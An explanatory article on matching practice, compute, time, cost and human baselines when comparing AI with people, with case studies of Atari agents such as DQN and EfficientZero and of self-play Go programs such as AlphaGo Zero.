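# Matching practice, time and computing power when comparing AI with humans

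## What can be matched in a comparison between people and AI

Researchers have compared artificial intelligence (AI) systems with people since the early days of the field, mostly by giving both the same task and comparing their scores. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½, and similar announcements have followed for Go, video games, reading tests and professional exams. A final score leaves out how long each side had practised, how much hardware was used, how many tries each side had and what the effort cost. People and machines differ by factors of thousands on some of these measures.

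According to *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), Kasparov pointed out that only the human player feels fear and needs rest, and argued that he should have been able to study Deep Blue's earlier games. IBM's team had prepared the machine most thoroughly in the openings they expected from him, although none of the preparation aimed at him came up in the games. Whether these differences undermine the result depends on what someone wants to conclude from it.

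### The resources

A tester can try to hold at least nine things equal.

| Resource | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Time, games or examples spent on the tested task, or ones close to it, before the test | A learner driver's forty hours of lessons |
| Prior knowledge | What a person or system brings from earlier learning, evolution or design | A Spanish speaker starting Italian already recognises many words |
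| Training compute | The total calculation used to build a model before the test | The oven time a bakery spends perfecting a recipe |
| Inference compute | The calculation a finished model uses while working on a task | The oven time for each loaf it then sells |
| Wall-clock time | Time that passes on an ordinary clock, however many machines or people work in parallel | Ten decorators finish in a day a house that would take one of them ten days |
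| Money | Everything someone pays for the result | A taxi and a bus make the same trip at different fares |
| Energy | The fuel, food or electricity behind the result | A car burns petrol on a trip that a cyclist makes on breakfast |
| Number of attempts | How many tries each side gets before someone records the score | A golfer takes twenty putts and counts the best |
| Interface | What each side perceives and the means by which it acts | One driver has a clean windscreen, another a fogged one |

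Several of these are harder to measure than to define. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, separates training from inference as the table does, but it measures both in "effective compute". This accounts for better algorithms, which can let one unit of calculation do what took two or more a year earlier. Two models from different years with the same raw training compute therefore had different amounts of effective compute. Developers also have no standard method for deciding which activities to count in the total, according to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025).

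Energy use is also hard to match because the total depends on what is counted. *Quote of the day by Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, has defended AI's electricity use by saying that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human". A resting human body uses roughly 100 watts, about a fifth of it in the brain. Two hundred hours of play therefore use about 4 kilowatt-hours if only the brain is counted and 20 if the whole body is. Including the player's childhood brings the total to well over 10,000 kilowatt-hours.

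The number of attempts can decide the result of a comparison. A system with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each try has about an 88% chance of solving it at least once in twenty independent tries. If someone can recognise the correct answer, having many tries makes a weak solver look strong.

Canaan and colleagues, who study AI in games, sorted complaints about human–machine contests into seven dimensions of fairness. Input fairness concerns what each player perceives. A person sees pixels and must scroll or click to see more, while a program may receive a structured list of every object and its state. Output fairness concerns the actions available to each player and their speed, strength and precision. Experience fairness means equal practice, including practice at closely related games. Knowledge fairness covers what others have compiled, such as opening books, tables of position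 values or a pre-trained neural network. Compute fairness covers calculating power, which is hard to compare because nobody can easily tell how much of a person's energy goes into the game, and counting the positions searched heavily favours computers. They suggest that money could also be used as a measure, especially when the question is whether a machine might replace people at a task. Psychological fairness concerns fear, joy and fatigue. Common-sense fairness, which heavily favoured people in 2019, concerns knowledge from outside the game, such as that dragons are dangerous and that a bomb may break a cracked wall.

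Input and output together make up the interface in the table above. The taxonomy, which its inventors call incomplete, doesn't separately cover wall-clock time or the number of attempts. It does show that people judge advantages differently in humans and machines. Officials equalise input and output between human competitors with weight classes and bans on performance-altering substances. A human player who knows more, calculates further ahead or keeps calmer counts as better, but the same advantages seem unfair in a machine.

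### Three claims in one sentence

"AI surpasses humans" can mean that the finished system performs better, that it learns better from the same experience, or that it does the job with fewer resources.

To show that one side performs better, a tester must give both the same questions, time limit, tools and number of attempts, and an interface that gives neither an advantage unrelated to the task. Practice and training compute may differ by any amount. A hospital that wants the most accurate reading of an X-ray has no reason to care how many X-rays each candidate has already seen. Yet published comparisons have failed to meet even this standard. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) re-examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten English language tests on which several systems had overtaken the human scores. On almost all of the ten,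 the systems had answered the full test, while people had answered only a sample of it. For one set of yes-or-no questions, the sample was 3% of the test.

To claim that one side learns better is to make a claim about sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level. Testing this requires equal practice and equal prior knowledge, or at least knowing how prior knowledge differs, but spending and computing power can differ freely. François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence itself as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Testers can't erase what a person already knows, so they look for tasks that are new to both sides. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, models play an obscure card-based board game repeatedly, taking notes, and are tested on whether their scores improve. Because the game is obscure, a model is unlikely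 to have memorised it in training, though both models and people can still draw on what they know about games in general.

To test whether AI costs less than people, a tester can fix the quality of the work and compare costs, or fix the budget and compare quality. Either way, all spending must be expressed in one unit. *TasteVal* (2026) plots scores on AI research tasks against cost in dollars, counting model fees and rented chips for AI and salaries of $119 an hour for people.

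An observer can judge that AI outperforms people under a time limit but learns less efficiently from data. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me*, the programmer geohot (2026) describes setting one model to direct several others in building a server. The server was faster than anything geohot could have written, "at least with any sort of time control". But geohot also notes that a brain receives little data, and sees much more room for models to improve on data efficiency.

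### An invented example

Suppose a person and an AI system both learn a new video game with a score out of 100. The person reaches 60 after 2 hours of play and 80 after 200 hours, and the 200 hours cost $5,000, or $25 an hour. The AI reaches 10 after 2 simulated hours and 95 after 20,000. Its developer runs the 20,000 hours in one day on 1,000 machines and pays $50,000, or $2.50 per simulated hour. Each machine completes 20 hours of play in 24 hours, so none plays faster than the person, and the speed comes entirely from running 1,000 machines at once.

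After 2 hours of practice each, the person beats the AI by 60 to 10. If they are given the same elapsed time instead, the AI wins, because its training takes one day, and in that day the person can play for at most 24 hours and scores between 60 and 80.

Matching money gives a less clear result. A budget of $5,000 buys the AI 2,000 simulated hours, but the example doesn't include a score for that amount of practice. The score can be estimated by assuming that each tenfold increase in practice adds 10 points for the person and 21.25 for the AI, which fits the scores above. On that assumption, the person scores 80 and the AI about 74 at $5,000. At $50,000, which pays for 2,000 hours of the person's practice, the person scores about 90 and the AI 95. The AI overtakes the person at roughly $18,000.

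| Held equal | Person | AI | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours of practice | 60 | 10 | Person |
| 200 hours of practice | 80 | about 53 (estimate) | Person |
| One day on the clock | 60 to 80 | 95 | AI |
| $5,000 | 80 | about 74 (estimate) | Person |
| $50,000 | about 90 (estimate) | 95 | AI |

Real learning curves bend and flatten, so the $18,000 figure is only as reliable as the assumption behind it. The example still shows why "equal money" is an incomplete rule until someone specifies the amount.

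Amortisation spreads a one-off training cost over every later use. If the developer makes 10,000 copies of the trained system, the $50,000 cost falls to $5 a copy. People cannot copy a skill, so training 10,000 players costs $5,000 each, or $50 million in total. With ten copies, the AI's training cost per player already equals the person's. Copying does not change the result at equal practice, because the AI still needed 20,000 hours to reach 95.

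*Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues, 2018) gives the general form of this calculation. If building a system costs *C* and the *j*-th use costs *C<sub>j</sub>*, then *n* uses cost *C* + *C<sub>1</sub>* + … + *C<sub>n</sub>* in total. As *n* grows, the building cost per use shrinks towards zero and the average cost per use approaches the cost of a typical use. Amortisation therefore lowers the average cost of a system that is expensive to train, but it doesn't lower the cost of running it. If a copy in the example used $40 of inference compute for each hour of play and a person charged $25, the AI would cost more per hour however many copies were run.

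Much also depends on which resources are counted. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of such evidence, discusses a 2025 study by Snell and colleagues, who reported equal accuracy on mathematics problems with up to four times less inference compute. Their method adjusts its use of compute to the difficulty of each question. To estimate that difficulty, they drew 2,048 sample answers per question, eight times the largest budget in their search experiments, and did not count those samples in the compute they reported. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues list eight kinds of resource behind an AI result (data, knowledge, software, hardware, human handling, computation, network and time). They found that the papers on five of DeepMind's Go programs accounted only partly for built-in knowledge and left out hardware.

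They also describe a way to rank systems without combining all the measures into one number. One system beats another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Otherwise, the choice is left to whoever has to use them. By that rule, neither player in the example beats the other, because the AI scores higher and takes less clock time but the person needs far less practice. With ten thousand copies, the AI also has a lower cost per player, but the person still needs less practice.

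### Whether full fairness is possible

Canaan and colleagues conclude that no contest can be completely fair unless the machine is essentially a flesh-and-blood human with a full history of human experiences. They reach this conclusion by trying to make each side more like the other. Deep Blue looked up openings in a database and searched future positions, so perhaps Kasparov should have had the same database and spare boards on which to try out moves. Each aid seems reasonable, and some philosophers hold that a tool a person thinks with is part of that person's mind. But if we keep adding aids, the human eventually has the whole chess program, and the same algorithm picks the moves for both sides.

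Taking techniques away from the machine to match the human works no better. A critic can object to the opening tables, then the search, then the trained network, calling each mere calculation or the following of written instructions. If every such technique counts as cheating, no machine could ever demonstrate mastery of anything. Nor can anyone sensibly reproduce human fatigue and fear in a program, since adding random errors at tense moments would defeat the purpose of building a strong player.

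This argument is persuasive against its stated target, the claim that success at a single game shows general human-level intelligence. It has much less force when the question is narrower. Canaan and colleagues remark that giving the Go program AlphaGo a camera and a robot arm would not have made its matches fairer, since seeing the board and placing stones are not part of being good at Go. By the same reasoning, a tester who wants to know whether a system learns a game from less play than a person can match hours of play and ignore electricity use. Canaan and colleagues also grant that unequal benchmarks have value. After a milestone, researchers often try to reduce the system's dependence on human expertise, huge amounts of practice or very fast reactions. In practical work, users may want a machine precisely for its speed.

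### Performance and competence

When only some differences between people and AI can be matched, researchers need a principle for choosing which ones to remove. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows psychology's distinction between competence and performance. Competence is what a system knows, meaning the internal rules and states behind an ability, and performance is what it does when prompted to use them. Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they know something about gravity and drop their toys because they are clumsy. Removing a limit on performance can also strengthen the case for a real gap in competence. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for speech, so researchers taught sign language to one named Nim, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

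Firestone proposes treating machines with the same care, for example by giving them human limits. Tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to people, can make an image-recognition network call a cat a dog, and many researchers took this as proof that networks process images very differently from people. Elsayed and colleagues showed that part of the difference came from the eye. When they placed a model of the human retina in front of such networks, an attacker could fool them only by adding features that looked doglike to people too. People who saw the altered picture briefly also called it a dog.

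Researchers can also limit people to match the machine. Networks confidently label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", which seems less absurd given that a network must choose from a fixed list and can't output "grey bars on a swirl". When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same pattern and a few labels from the network's list, they picked the network's answer more often than chance would predict. Where it makes no sense to limit either side, Firestone suggests giving each a different task that suits it, as psychologists reward rats with water and adults with money. A single test doesn't have to use all of these methods.

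His examples come from image classifiers of the 2010s, but his reasoning does not depend on them. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction to language models, and *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank in which incidental demands of a task hid what a model could do. Conditions cannot be fully equalised on the human side either. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that an algorithm can repeat a task without tiring, while a driver looking for pedestrians cannot set aside everything else they know about how pedestrians behave.

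An employer cares about performance under the conditions of the job. Someone who wants to know what a system could do with a better interface, more time or a clearer instruction is asking about competence, and can conclude little from one low score.

### Which people

In the invented example, the AI scored 95 and the trained person 80. The AI would lead a novice with 2 hours of play by 35 points and lose to a record holder who scored 98. "Human level" therefore has no fixed meaning until someone names the comparison group, which could be novices, typical adults, experts or the best people alive. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group under stated conditions.

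Deep Blue played the world chess champion, but the human scores on many language tests came from online pieceworkers. Declerck and colleagues found pay as low as $3.60 an hour on one SuperGLUE task and no stated rate on another, where people got about 18% of the answers wrong. They suspect that poor pay explains some of the gap between people and machines. Some comparisons make the opposite error and score a machine against an inflated idea of what people can do, a habit that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation".

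*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes comparing AI with a standard reference group, a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education (roughly a high-school diploma). The people would get the same tasks, instructions, answer format and outside tools as the AI. The comparison would measure the share of the sample that the AI outperforms in each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. A system above the median in all ten would match at least half the sample in every faculty, and one at the 99th percentile would match nearly everyone.

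Measuring human ability with a sample of adults works well for describing a typical adult but poorly for describing an expert. In a sample of 1,000 people, the 99th percentile depends on the ten highest scorers, and few of them are likely to specialize in what the task requires. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. They measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware. They also prefer to test the whole system, including its harness, the software that gives a model memory, tools and a way to act. Because a harness with web search turns a test of historical memory into a test of searching, they want people to have the same tools.

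Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, would replace the sample with the population of the world, which removes the arbitrary choice of group. They rate a question's difficulty as −log<sub>B</sub>(*p*), where *p* is the share of all people who could answer it. With a base *B* of 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2, and one that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. Since nobody has tested the whole world, they ask language models to extrapolate from groups with known results. These estimates are fairly rough. When the researchers checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on a set of reasoning puzzles but 12 to 16 on international school tests in mathematics and science.

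*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, reports no human pass rate. The stated reason is that the rate would depend on the modellers' experience, the time they had and whether anyone reviewed their work, none of which has a standard setting. It instead estimates how long a human modeller would need for each task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ability, allows developers to omit a human baseline but asks them to explain why and to justify whatever reference point they use instead. Developers who do test people should state how many took part and report any important difference between the test given to people and the one given to the model.

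## Atari games and two hours of practice

In February 2015 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published a program that had learned to play 49 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the late 1970s. The program, called a deep Q-network or DQN, received the pixels on the screen, the score and a list of possible moves, but not the rules. DQN learns by reinforcement: it tries moves and adjusts itself towards those that lead to more points. For each screen, a neural network estimates how many points would eventually follow from each move. The program usually makes the move with the highest estimate, but sometimes makes a random one to find new possibilities. It corrects the network when the points differ from the estimate. The researchers used the same design and settings for every game but trained a separate copy for each.

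Some Atari games hand out points by the thousand and others one at a time, so the researchers rescaled the results. Apart from a factor of 100, the formula that Kumaran and Hassabis gave in *From Pixels to Actions* (2015) is:

human-normalised score = (agent's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

On this scale, random play gets 0 and the human reference gets 1, or 100%. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 points and the human reference is 30.5, so an agent with 16.1 points gets 0.5. The scale has no upper limit, and an agent with 400 points gets almost 14.

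The human score in the formula came from one professional games tester, who had practiced each game for about two hours. DQN reached more than 75% of the tester's level in more than half of the games.

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) calculated that the 200 million frames DQN trained on for each game amounted to about 924 hours of play at 60 frames a second, or 38 days without a break. That is almost 500 times the tester's two hours. DQN also stored its past play and trained on each frame about eight more times. The tester had probably played some of the games before, so two hours is a low estimate of the human's practice, but hardly low enough to close the gap.

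Their main example was Frostbite, in which the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo before time runs out. After 924 hours, DQN had less than 10% of the tester's score, while two improved versions reached 83% and 96%. The first improved version had only 46% after 231 hours, 19% after 116 hours and less than 3.5% after two hours, compared with about 1.5% for random play. Two of the researchers, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, also tried the game after watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube. The tester had averaged 4,335 points. Ullman scored 7,810 after about 15 minutes of practice, and Tenenbaum scored 6,710 after no more than 20. This was an informal trial with two players who had seen a video, but it suggests that the tester's score was not very hard to beat.

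### The tester and the record holder

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, compared agents with the human world record instead of the tester's score in each of 58 games. With the tester's score set at 100%, the median world record is about 4,400%. Rainbow, a successor to DQN that combined six improvements, had a median of about 200% on that scale, which is why people called such agents superhuman. With the world record set at 100% instead, an upgraded agent called Rainbow-IQN had a median of 3.1% and beat the record in 4 of the 58 games.

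The time limit for each game also affects the comparison. Earlier papers stopped a game after 5 or 30 minutes, while people had set their records over several hours. Rainbow-IQN beat no records with a 5-minute limit, one with a 30-minute limit and four with no limit. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, and its score mostly depends on how long the tester lets it play.

Some of the agents' failures came from how researchers had trained them. To keep learning stable, the training caps each reward at 1 point, so a strike in Bowling is worth no more than a single pin and the agent learns to avoid strikes. Other failures came from missing knowledge. In River Raid, a person recognises the fuel containers, but an agent shoots them for immediate points, even though collecting the fuel would let it fly for longer.

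Comparing agents with record holders is the right test of whether a finished system plays better than the best people. It doesn't test sample efficiency, because record lists don't include hours of practice, and some record holders may well have played for more than 924 hours. Researchers still use both comparisons. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that average more than 10,000% of the tester's level but remain far from the world records. As recently as July 2026, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) used the 2015 human scores, which come from one tester's sessions, as its fixed reference for "human level".

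### Two hours each

In 2019 Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues proposed a test, now called Atari 100k, that gives the agent about as much practice as the human tester had. The agent gets 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. It holds each move for four frames, so 100,000 steps last 400,000 frames, or 1.85 hours of play according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). The choice of games favours the agents somewhat. According to *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026), the 26 games need neither advanced exploration nor memory. They do not include Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and people do far better than DQN.

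Kaiser's own agent, SimPLe, learned to predict how the video would continue after each possible move, then practised inside its predictions. Such a predictor is called a world model. SimPLe reached a mean of 0.44 and a median of 0.14 across the games, and beat the tester at only two, Crazy Climber and Krull.

EfficientZero, the agent introduced by Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, was the first to beat the tester on both measures. One network compresses the screen into a list of numbers that describes the situation. A second network takes this description and a possible move, and predicts the next description. Other networks predict future points and suggest promising moves. The agent can apply these networks repeatedly to try out long sequences of moves without playing the real game. It runs 50 simulations before each real move, spending most of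 them on the more promising sequences, and then trains itself to prefer the moves that this search favoured.

MuZero, an earlier agent of the same design, had a mean of only 0.56 with two hours of play. The biggest improvement in EfficientZero was to compare each predicted description with the one computed from the actual next screen. A game returns only one number per step, often zero, while the description contains hundreds of numbers, so each real step corrects the world model in much more detail. Without this comparison, the mean fell from 1.94 to 0.88.

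EfficientZero also predicts the total points over several steps rather than when each point will come. Anyone watching Pong can tell that a motionless player will miss the ball, but not exactly which frame the opponent will score in. Finally, the agent's stored games come from earlier, weaker versions of itself, so it keeps only the first few rewards from an old sequence and estimates the rest with its current model. Removing either of these changes lowered the mean to about 1.5.

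Under its published settings, the agent makes 120,000 updates of 256 samples each from its two hours of play. It therefore trains on each of the 100,000 stored steps about 300 times on average, while DQN reused each frame about eight times. The searches during play alone add 5 million simulated steps, which would take more than 90 hours at the game's normal speed.

Whether those 90 hours count as practice depends on the purpose of the measurement. Counting only real steps makes sense for a robot that can break things or a medical system that learns from patients, because real experience is scarce and simulated experience is plentiful. It is less clear for a comparison with human learning, because people also rehearse moves in their heads, though probably not for the equivalent of 90 hours in an afternoon.

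### Scores since 2021

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) introduced BBF, which passed the tester's score without a world model or search. BBF uses a much larger network than its predecessors and makes eight updates for every step of play, while DQN makes one every four steps. With so little data, a large network tends to memorise its early experience, so BBF regularly resets part of the network. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) returned to world models. Its agent needs fewer simulations than EfficientZero and uses its search to re-estimate the value of old experience.

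| Player | Play per game | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tester | about 2 hours | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DQN (2015) | about 925 hours | 2.20 | 0.96 |
| SimPLe (2019) | about 2 hours | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | about 2 hours | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | about 2 hours | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| BBF (2023) | about 2 hours | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | about 2 hours | 2.43 | 1.29 |

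These figures come from Ye and colleagues for DQN on the same 26 games and from Wang and colleagues for the other agents. The practice needed for a DQN-like result fell by a factor of about 500 in six years.

Who is ahead can depend on whether the scores are compared by mean or median. DreamerV3, another agent with a world model, beats the tester on the mean but reaches only about half the tester's level on the median. A huge score in one game can raise the mean enough to make up for failure in several others, but the median is the middle result, so the size of the largest scores doesn't affect it.

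The scores Wang and colleagues list for EfficientZero V2 in each game have a mean of about 2.68 and a median of about 1.23, slightly different from the averages they state. Five games (Breakout, Demon Attack, Asterix, Krull and Boxing) account for two-thirds of the total, and the other 21 have a mean of about 1.08. The agent beats the tester in 15 games and loses in 11, some of them badly. It scores about 100 points in Private Eye, where the tester scored almost 70,000, and zero in Freeway.

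With equal practice, the best of these agents is slightly ahead of the tester in a typical game, but the tester still scores higher in two games in five, including Frostbite. EfficientZero V2 reaches about 25% of the tester's level in Frostbite, and BBF about 54%. Both are far above the 3.5% that Lake and colleagues cited for two hours of play, although that test used different starting positions.

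### The price in computing

In July 2025 *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* still named EfficientZero V2 as the best agent on Atari 100k. In November 2026 Feigenbaum and colleagues reported that using five BBF networks instead of one raised the score from 0.84 to 0.96. Their combined agent averages the networks' estimates, so any one network's errors matter less. Both scores are interquartile means, which drop the highest and lowest quarters of the results and average the rest, so that easy games such as Breakout and Krull can't dominate.

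Both figures are below the tester's score of 1, while BBF's inventors had reported more than 1. The difference is probably due to computing power, which Feigenbaum and colleagues saved by making two updates per step for both agents instead of the usual eight. They expect that more updates would help their own agent as well.

Their gain of about 14% took 8.11 times as much computing. Extra computing doesn't always raise the score. Enlarging a single BBF network to roughly the size of all five together made training take 14 times as long on the same hardware, and the score fell to 0.72, probably because the network memorised its limited experience.

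When play is unlimited, an agent can also make the opposite exchange, using more play and less computation per step. Toromanoff and colleagues trained an agent on 200 million frames of a game in a little under a week on one graphics processor. That is about 925 hours of play, while a person who never slept could play for only 168 hours in a week, so equal clock time favours the agent here too.

### What people already know

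Atari 100k equalises practice but not prior knowledge. The agents in the table start with random networks, while the tester had a lifetime of experience with objects and games. Kumaran and Hassabis noted in 2015 that people learn Breakout quickly because they have bounced a ball off a wall before. A reviewer of Lake and colleagues objected that people and DQN were solving different tasks. Lake and colleagues agreed, but replied that people never start from scratch and that this is why they succeed. A machine meant to learn like a person would have to acquire and use similar knowledge.

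In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps people. They built a simple platform game, then changed how it looked without changing its structure. Some versions replaced recognisable pictures, such as ladders and hazards, with plain coloured blocks. Others made it hard to tell which parts of the screen were objects. People finished the original game in under 2 minutes, but needed more than 20 when the familiar cues were removed. Knowing that objects matter, and that things which look alike behave alike, helped people more than recognising particular things. When the researchers changed only the textures, people took about twice as long, while a reinforcement learner did about as well as before because it had no prior expectations about the pictures.

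A large part of the human advantage in a new game therefore comes from knowledge that people bring with them, though the experiment doesn't show that all of it does. Players of the altered game still knew that games have goals and that keys move a character. They were also still quick compared with machines at the time. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports that a curiosity-driven agent needed 4 million key presses, or about 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game. If that game was about as hard as the altered one, people without their usual cues were still roughly a hundred times faster.

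In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), Pedro Tsividis and colleagues gave a machine some of the knowledge people bring to games, rather than taking that knowledge away from people. Their system assumes that a game consists of objects of various kinds, that contact between objects has effects, and that some objects pursue goals. It considers many possible sets of rules, gives more weight to those that fit the play so far, and chooses moves that help it learn the rules or win. On 90 simple Atari-style games, it learned about as fast as people, within minutes of play.

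This is good evidence that the right assumptions can remove most of the gap in practice time between AI and people, at least in simple games. It is weaker evidence about learning in general, because the researchers gave the system some help in advance. They supplied a list of objects, whereas DQN had to interpret pixels, and a language for stating its guesses that suited the rules of these games. People's assumptions came from evolution and childhood, which nobody counts as practice either.

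Many earlier ordinary Atari agents also had help, because they received only the buttons that work in the game being played and a signal whenever they lost a life. Toromanoff and colleagues removed both aids and made the console occasionally repeat the previous move, which stops an agent from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. Rainbow's median score relative to the world records then fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. EfficientZero's published settings still include the signal for a lost life.

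### Games that are new to the machine

Julian Togelius of New York University and colleagues argue that such results are little evidence of an ability to pick up a new game. They write in a 2026 paper, covered by Popular Science, that when a large language model faces a game it has not seen, "the result is almost certain failure". They propose a harder test in which one system would have to win the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without training on any of them beforehand and with about as much playing time as a person needs. They think researchers are nowhere near passing this test and are not seriously trying.

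Atari 100k meets only the condition on playing time. Its agents train a new network for each game, and researchers have refined their methods on the same 26 games since 2019, so the November 2026 result is not evidence against Togelius. Tsividis and colleagues did build a system that learned unfamiliar games at a human pace, but those games were small and had clear goals. Commercial games are often open-ended. In *Red Dead Redemption*, for example, the missions have definite endings, but it is much less clear what winning the whole game would mean.

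More recent systems start with far more knowledge than DQN did. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, adds the reasoning of the company's Gemini language model to an agent for 3D games. The company calls it a significant step towards playing games it wasn't trained on. Togelius and colleagues reply that such models are still far from matching a human player. The claim of "almost certain failure" is stronger, and it depends on whether failure means not winning or not improving with play. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, measures how well models handle a game the first time they play it.

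## Self-play in Go, StarCraft and Dota

An agent can learn an Atari game with only the game itself, but to learn Go it also needs an opponent, and strong human opponents are scarce and slow. Self-play removes the need for them by having a program play both sides. DeepMind used it to train AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by 4 games to 1 in Seoul in March 2016. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), experts in computer games had expected even grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away.

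### How a program practises against itself

AlphaGo learned partly from people. As *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, DeepMind first trained it to imitate expert moves, then improved it through self-play, and then trained another network to judge who was winning. Its successor of 2017, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. Its training repeated four steps:

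1. A neural network looks at the board and gives every legal move a probability, along with an estimate of who will win. At first its answers are close to random.
2. Before each move, the program searches ahead as EfficientZero does, but with 1,600 simulations and the real rules instead of a learned world model. It then favours the move it has explored most.
3. It does this for both colours until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
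4. The network trains on the finished games. It shifts its probabilities towards the moves the search preferred and its estimates towards the actual results. The improved network then plays the next games.

Looking ahead usually gives a better move than the network's first guess, so the network can improve by copying those better moves. Its opponent improves at the same pace, which keeps the games from becoming too easy or too hard. AlphaZero, a later version that also plays chess and the Japanese game shogi, uses almost the same procedure.

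Self-play takes almost no human effort, but it needs a lot of hardware. Nobody has to find an opponent or mark the moves, and thousands of games can run at once. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, to play its games and 64 more to train the network, according to Liu and Wang's *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026). Its chess training took nine hours, according to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019). It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest.

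| Player | Games played | Multiple of Lee Sedol's total |
|---|---|---|
| Lee Sedol, whole life | about 50,000 | 1 |
| AlphaGo, before the Seoul match | 100 million or more | at least 2,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days | 4.9 million | about 100 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | 29 million | about 580 |
| AlphaZero, chess only | 20 to 44 million | 400 to 880 |

The first two figures come from Lake and colleagues, and the AlphaGo Zero figures come from DeepMind. For AlphaZero, *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) gives about 20 million games, while DeepMind's own paper gives 44 million for the full nine hours. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee.

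Lee's total is a guess, but a reasonable one, equal to about five games a day for 27 years. It excludes games he studied but didn't play. AlphaGo also learned from 160,000 human games, more than three times Lee's total. The machine figures exclude simulations. A game of Go lasts about 200 moves, so AlphaGo Zero ran about 320,000 simulations for each game in the table.

Programs and people also begin with different prior knowledge. Canaan and colleagues cite the psychologist Gary Marcus, who objected to the claim that these programs start from a blank slate. The programs' designers supplied the rules and the method of searching ahead, both of which a person has to learn. The programs also need more training before they can play a variant of the game, while people adapt to a different board or a third player without much trouble.

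### Go with a human's number of games

In May and June 2016, just after the Seoul match, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers about 32 milestones for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). One milestone was beating the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played, and the question gave Lee's 50,000 games as a reference. The 42 researchers who answered gave even odds of reaching this within 17.6 years, or by about the start of 2034. AlphaGo had already beaten Lee without this limit, so the limit accounted for nearly all of the expected delay. Researchers expected programs to beat the best StarCraft players much sooner, in six years.

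The forecast depends heavily on how the question is asked. Half of the respondents named the year when they thought the chance would reach 50%, and the others gave the chance for fixed years. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023) gives a median of 8.5 years for those who named a year, a date that passed at the end of 2024. According to the same article, nobody had reached the milestone by February 2023.

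Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the question in October 2023 in a survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The forecast had barely changed despite seven years of progress. Respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks, including the Go task, at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years, which puts the date for Go no later than about 2033. They expected only one of the other 32 tasks to take longer than Go.

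No published program appears to have met the milestone since. KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu released in 2019, reached the top level with far less computing than AlphaZero, but its main training run still took about 4 million games, or 80 human careers' worth. In January 2026 Liu and Wang reported that their program QZero had reached roughly AlphaGo's level in five months on seven ordinary graphics processors, using no human games and no search during training. That saves a lot of hardware, but it is not evidence that QZero learned from fewer games. Rotating and reflecting a Go position gives eight equivalent positions, which provides more training data when games are limited. Liu and Wang chose not to train on all eight because they had plenty of data.

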